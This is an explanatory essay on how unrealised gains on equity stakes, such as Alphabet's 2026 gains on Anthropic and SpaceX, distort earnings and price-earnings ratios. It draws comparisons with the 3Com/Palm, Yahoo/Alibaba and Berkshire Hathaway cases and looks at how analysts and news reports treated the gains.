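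An experiment suggests more serious confusion among amateur investors. In *Other Comprehensive Income* (2024), 240 people recruited online read accounts for an invented toolmaker with an unrealised gain or loss. Some saw the gain or loss included in net income, and others saw it listed separately below. Participants then chose a price-earnings ratio (share price divided by yearly earnings per share) between 10 and 20 for the firm.

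In the gain version, net income was $136,000 with the gain and $88,000 without it. Suppose a ratio of 15 is right for the $88,000 of ordinary profit. The firm is then worth $1.32 million plus the $48,000 gain, or about 10 times the $136,000. Participants should therefore have chosen a lower ratio when net income included the gain, but the study reports that they chose a higher one.

However, the study's appendix swaps the labels on the two gain statements. If the researchers also swapped them in the data, the true result would be the opposite of the one reported.

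### Alphabet at 9 or 30 times earnings

Alphabet's price-earnings ratio shows how much the treatment of a stake can matter. The company's shares last traded at $342.09 on July 22, 2026, the day it published its second-quarter results (Johansen, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Down 1.5%*).

| | With gains on stakes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share, second quarter | $9.11 | $2.85 |
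| Multiplied by four | $36.44 | $11.40 |
| Share price | $342.09 | $342.09 |
| **Price-earnings ratio** | **9.4** | **30.0** |

A ratio of 9.4 is typical of a company that investors expect to stagnate, while a ratio of 30 suggests that they expect strong growth. Only the ratio of 30 is a sensible guide to their expectations, because Alphabet is unlikely to gain $99 billion on its stakes every quarter.

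Most financial websites calculate the price-earnings ratio from the last four quarters' earnings instead of multiplying one quarter's by four. Alphabet earned about $244 billion over those four quarters and was worth $4.23 trillion, a ratio of about 17. That looks more plausible than 9.4, so it might be more misleading. The record gain will stay in the four-quarter total until Alphabet reports its results for the second quarter of 2027.

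The market's reaction suggests that investors didn't treat Alphabet's gains on its stakes as operating profit. If they had valued the $77.1 billion of after-tax gains at 30 times, as they did Alphabet's other profit, they would have added about $2.3 trillion to the company's value. Instead, the shares fell more than 7% the next day. Worries about capital spending can explain a fall, but they could hardly have offset an increase of that size.

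Alphabet's slump in October is harder to interpret, because its earnings were disappointing even without the losses on its stakes.

Siegler, in *Buyer Beware Big Tech Gains (and Losses) Boosted By Big AI*, quotes a news report from a year earlier that investors had "rewarded" Alphabet and Amazon for third-quarter profits boosted by Anthropic. Both companies' shares rose after the results, but not in proportion to the gains on their Anthropic stakes. Alphabet's gain was slightly larger, yet its shares rose 2.5% while Amazon's rose 9.6%. Both companies had also reported good results from their main businesses.

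Berkshire Hathaway is an older example. It earned $81.4 billion in 2019, of which $53.7 billion came from a rise in unrealised gains, according to CPA Academy. Its net income had been only about $4 billion in 2018, when share prices fell. Profit rose about twentyfold in 2019, but Berkshire's own shares rose just 11%, much less than the S&P 500. But Warren Buffett had already told shareholders to ignore the new profit figure, which includes unrealised gains.

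### Valuing the business and the stake separately

A firm that owns large stakes is easier to value in two parts:

value per share = (multiple × operating earnings per share) + (stakes after tax, per share)

Operating earnings here means profit after tax, excluding gains and losses on stakes. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet recorded its SpaceX shares and unlisted stakes at $218 billion. Assuming they cost about $50 billion and Alphabet would pay 22% tax on the gain, they were worth about $181 billion after tax, or $15 for each of its 12.3 billion shares. Subtracting that from the share price leaves $327 a share for the main business, or about 29 times its operating earnings.

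Suppose an investor values the main business at a multiple of 25, or $285 a share (25 × $11.40). Adding the stakes brings the total to $300.

An investor who applied the same multiple to total earnings would get $911 (25 × $36.44). Adding the stakes would bring the total to $926 but count the second-quarter gain twice, once in earnings and again in the value of the stakes. The gain was worth $6.26 a share, but treating it as profit that recurs every quarter and applying the multiple adds $626 to the valuation.

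Leaving the stakes out altogether would be a much smaller mistake, at $15 a share, though that could change if the stakes keep growing. The two parts of the formula are also linked, because if Anthropic ran into trouble, Alphabet's stake would lose value and its cloud business could lose a large customer.

### When a stake seems worth more than its owner

Markets have sometimes priced a stake and its owner inconsistently. The best-known case is 3Com, a maker of computer networking equipment that owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On March 2, 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

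In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) compare the share prices of 3Com and Palm. Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day of trading, so the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share were worth $145. Yet a 3Com share closed at $81.81. The market therefore valued the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion, even though it had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

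Newspapers explained the anomaly the next day, but it lasted for months. The obvious bet was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short. Few investors could do this, because Palm shares were very expensive or impossible to borrow. The difficulty of borrowing explains why sceptics couldn't correct the price, but not why anyone bought Palm directly when 3Com offered the same shares more cheaply. Lamont and Thaler conclude that some buyers were irrational or badly informed.

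They looked for every similar case between 1996 and 2000 and found 18. In six of them the market clearly gave the rest of the parent company a negative value, and in three more the result was marginal. They looked for errors large enough to spot without a theory of fair value, so they could have missed smaller errors in the other nine.

Investors gave 3Com too little credit for its stake, judged at market prices, which is the opposite of what critics say about Alphabet. But the case supports a different worry, that the market price of a fashionable company can be badly wrong and a firm that owns part of it must still use that price in its accounts.

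Yahoo's stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba looked like a similar anomaly. Yahoo invested $1 billion in Alibaba in 2005. When Alibaba listed in New York in September 2014, Yahoo's remaining stake of about 15% was worth roughly $36 billion, and its stake in Yahoo Japan was worth about $8 billion more. The market valued the whole of Yahoo at only about $41 billion, so its own websites and cash seemed to have a negative value.

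Tax explains much of the puzzle. If Yahoo had sold both stakes and paid tax at 37% on nearly the whole amount, it would have kept about $28 billion, leaving $13 billion of its market value for everything else. Investors had good reason to allow for the tax, because Yahoo dropped a plan to pass its Alibaba shares to shareholders tax-free after the American tax authority declined in 2015 to confirm that the transfer would be untaxed. Verizon bought Yahoo's main business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion.

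The same kind of test would be almost useless for Alphabet. Its stakes were worth only about 5% of its market value in June 2026, so investors could misprice them considerably without producing anything as obvious as a negative value.

### Does a successful stake deserve a reward?

Shareholders benefit when a stake their company owns rises in value, even if the company hasn't sold it. Siegler argues that there is "no actual profit here", because no cash has reached the companies, but they could sell the stakes. Someone whose house doubles in value is richer, though they would be unwise to budget as if it will double every year. A fair reward is therefore about a dollar of market value for each dollar of gain, after tax and any discount for stakes that are hard to sell.

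Managers may also deserve credit for deciding to invest. Alphabet first put $300 million into Anthropic in April 2023, according to Roytburg, and had invested $13.3 billion by July 2026. If all the unlisted shares it revalued in the second quarter were in Anthropic, that investment had grown to $87.9 billion, 6.6 times its cost.

A stake in a rival also works as insurance. If customers leave Google's Gemini for Anthropic's Claude, Alphabet loses business but its shares in Anthropic should rise. This protection is only partial, because Alphabet's recorded stake was about 9% of Anthropic's valuation. If Anthropic's success reduced the value of Google's business by $300 billion, Anthropic would have to gain about $3.3 trillion in value for the stake to make up the loss, even before tax. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, Alphabet's shareholders have also been able to protect themselves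 by buying Anthropic shares directly.

None of this shows that Alphabet is good at running AI operations. Yahoo's stake in Alibaba was one of the most profitable investments in the history of the internet, but Yahoo's own business declined. Its gains on the stake weren't evidence that it was good at online commerce. Alphabet's early investment in SpaceX is likewise weak evidence of the quality of Google's chips or models.

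The two skills can overlap, though. Google's researchers were probably better placed than most investors to judge Anthropic's founders, and Google's computing capacity gave Anthropic more reason to accept its money. But if Google's data centres are good, customers should pay to use them, and operating income will reflect that without counting gains on the stake.

A dollar of gains on stakes would justify adding more than a dollar to Alphabet's market value only if its managers could repeat their success. Anthropic and SpaceX are very good results, but two successes are limited evidence that the managers can do it again.

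The rest of the portfolio has gained less on paper. Alphabet's unlisted shares cost $47.6 billion in total. If $13.3 billion of that went to Anthropic, the others cost about $34 billion, and Alphabet recorded them at $36.4 billion in June 2026. Some of those recorded values are probably out of date and too low, but they still give shareholders little reason to pay extra for the next investment.

### Who adjusts the figures, and who may be misled

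Professional analysts usually remove gains on stakes before they value a company. Several insurance analysts told Amornsiripanitch and colleagues that they exclude investment gains from core earnings, then use core earnings to set their target prices. In *Alphabet earnings*, Morningstar kept its estimate of fair value at $433 a share after the record quarter and directed investors to growth in the cloud and advertising businesses. Even adding the whole gain would have raised that estimate by only 1.4%.

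New Constructs notes that the effect of a gain on the income statement is fairly easy to reverse, but its effect on the balance sheet is not. If an analyst removes the gain from profit but leaves the stake in invested capital, the calculated return on invested capital will be too low for the main business.

Many news reports were less careful. Jones (2026), in *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $6.24 EPS*, compared earnings of $9.11 a share, including the gains, with a forecast of $2.87 that excluded them.

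Ortutay (2026) has a similar headline, *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom*, but explains in the article that Alphabet published no adjusted figure to compare with the forecast. StockStory (2026) reported a "215% beat" in *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q2 CY2026* but attributed most of it to gains on stakes.

Even specialists sometimes skip the adjustment for gains on stakes. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026), a note from the data company S&P Global, listed earnings that "significantly outpaced expectations" among the quarter's main points.

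Stock screens, which sort thousands of companies by simple measures such as the price-earnings ratio, are probably a bigger risk than headlines. In July 2026, Alphabet traded at about 17 times its last four quarters' earnings, so it would have passed a screen for shares priced below 20 times earnings. A fund that automatically follows such a rule would buy the shares as a bargain, even though their price was about 30 times earnings excluding the gains on its stakes.

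At a company as large as Alphabet, well-informed investors can trade against buyers who treat gains on stakes as operating profit. They are less likely to do so at small companies with few analysts, where a single large gain could distort the share price for longer.
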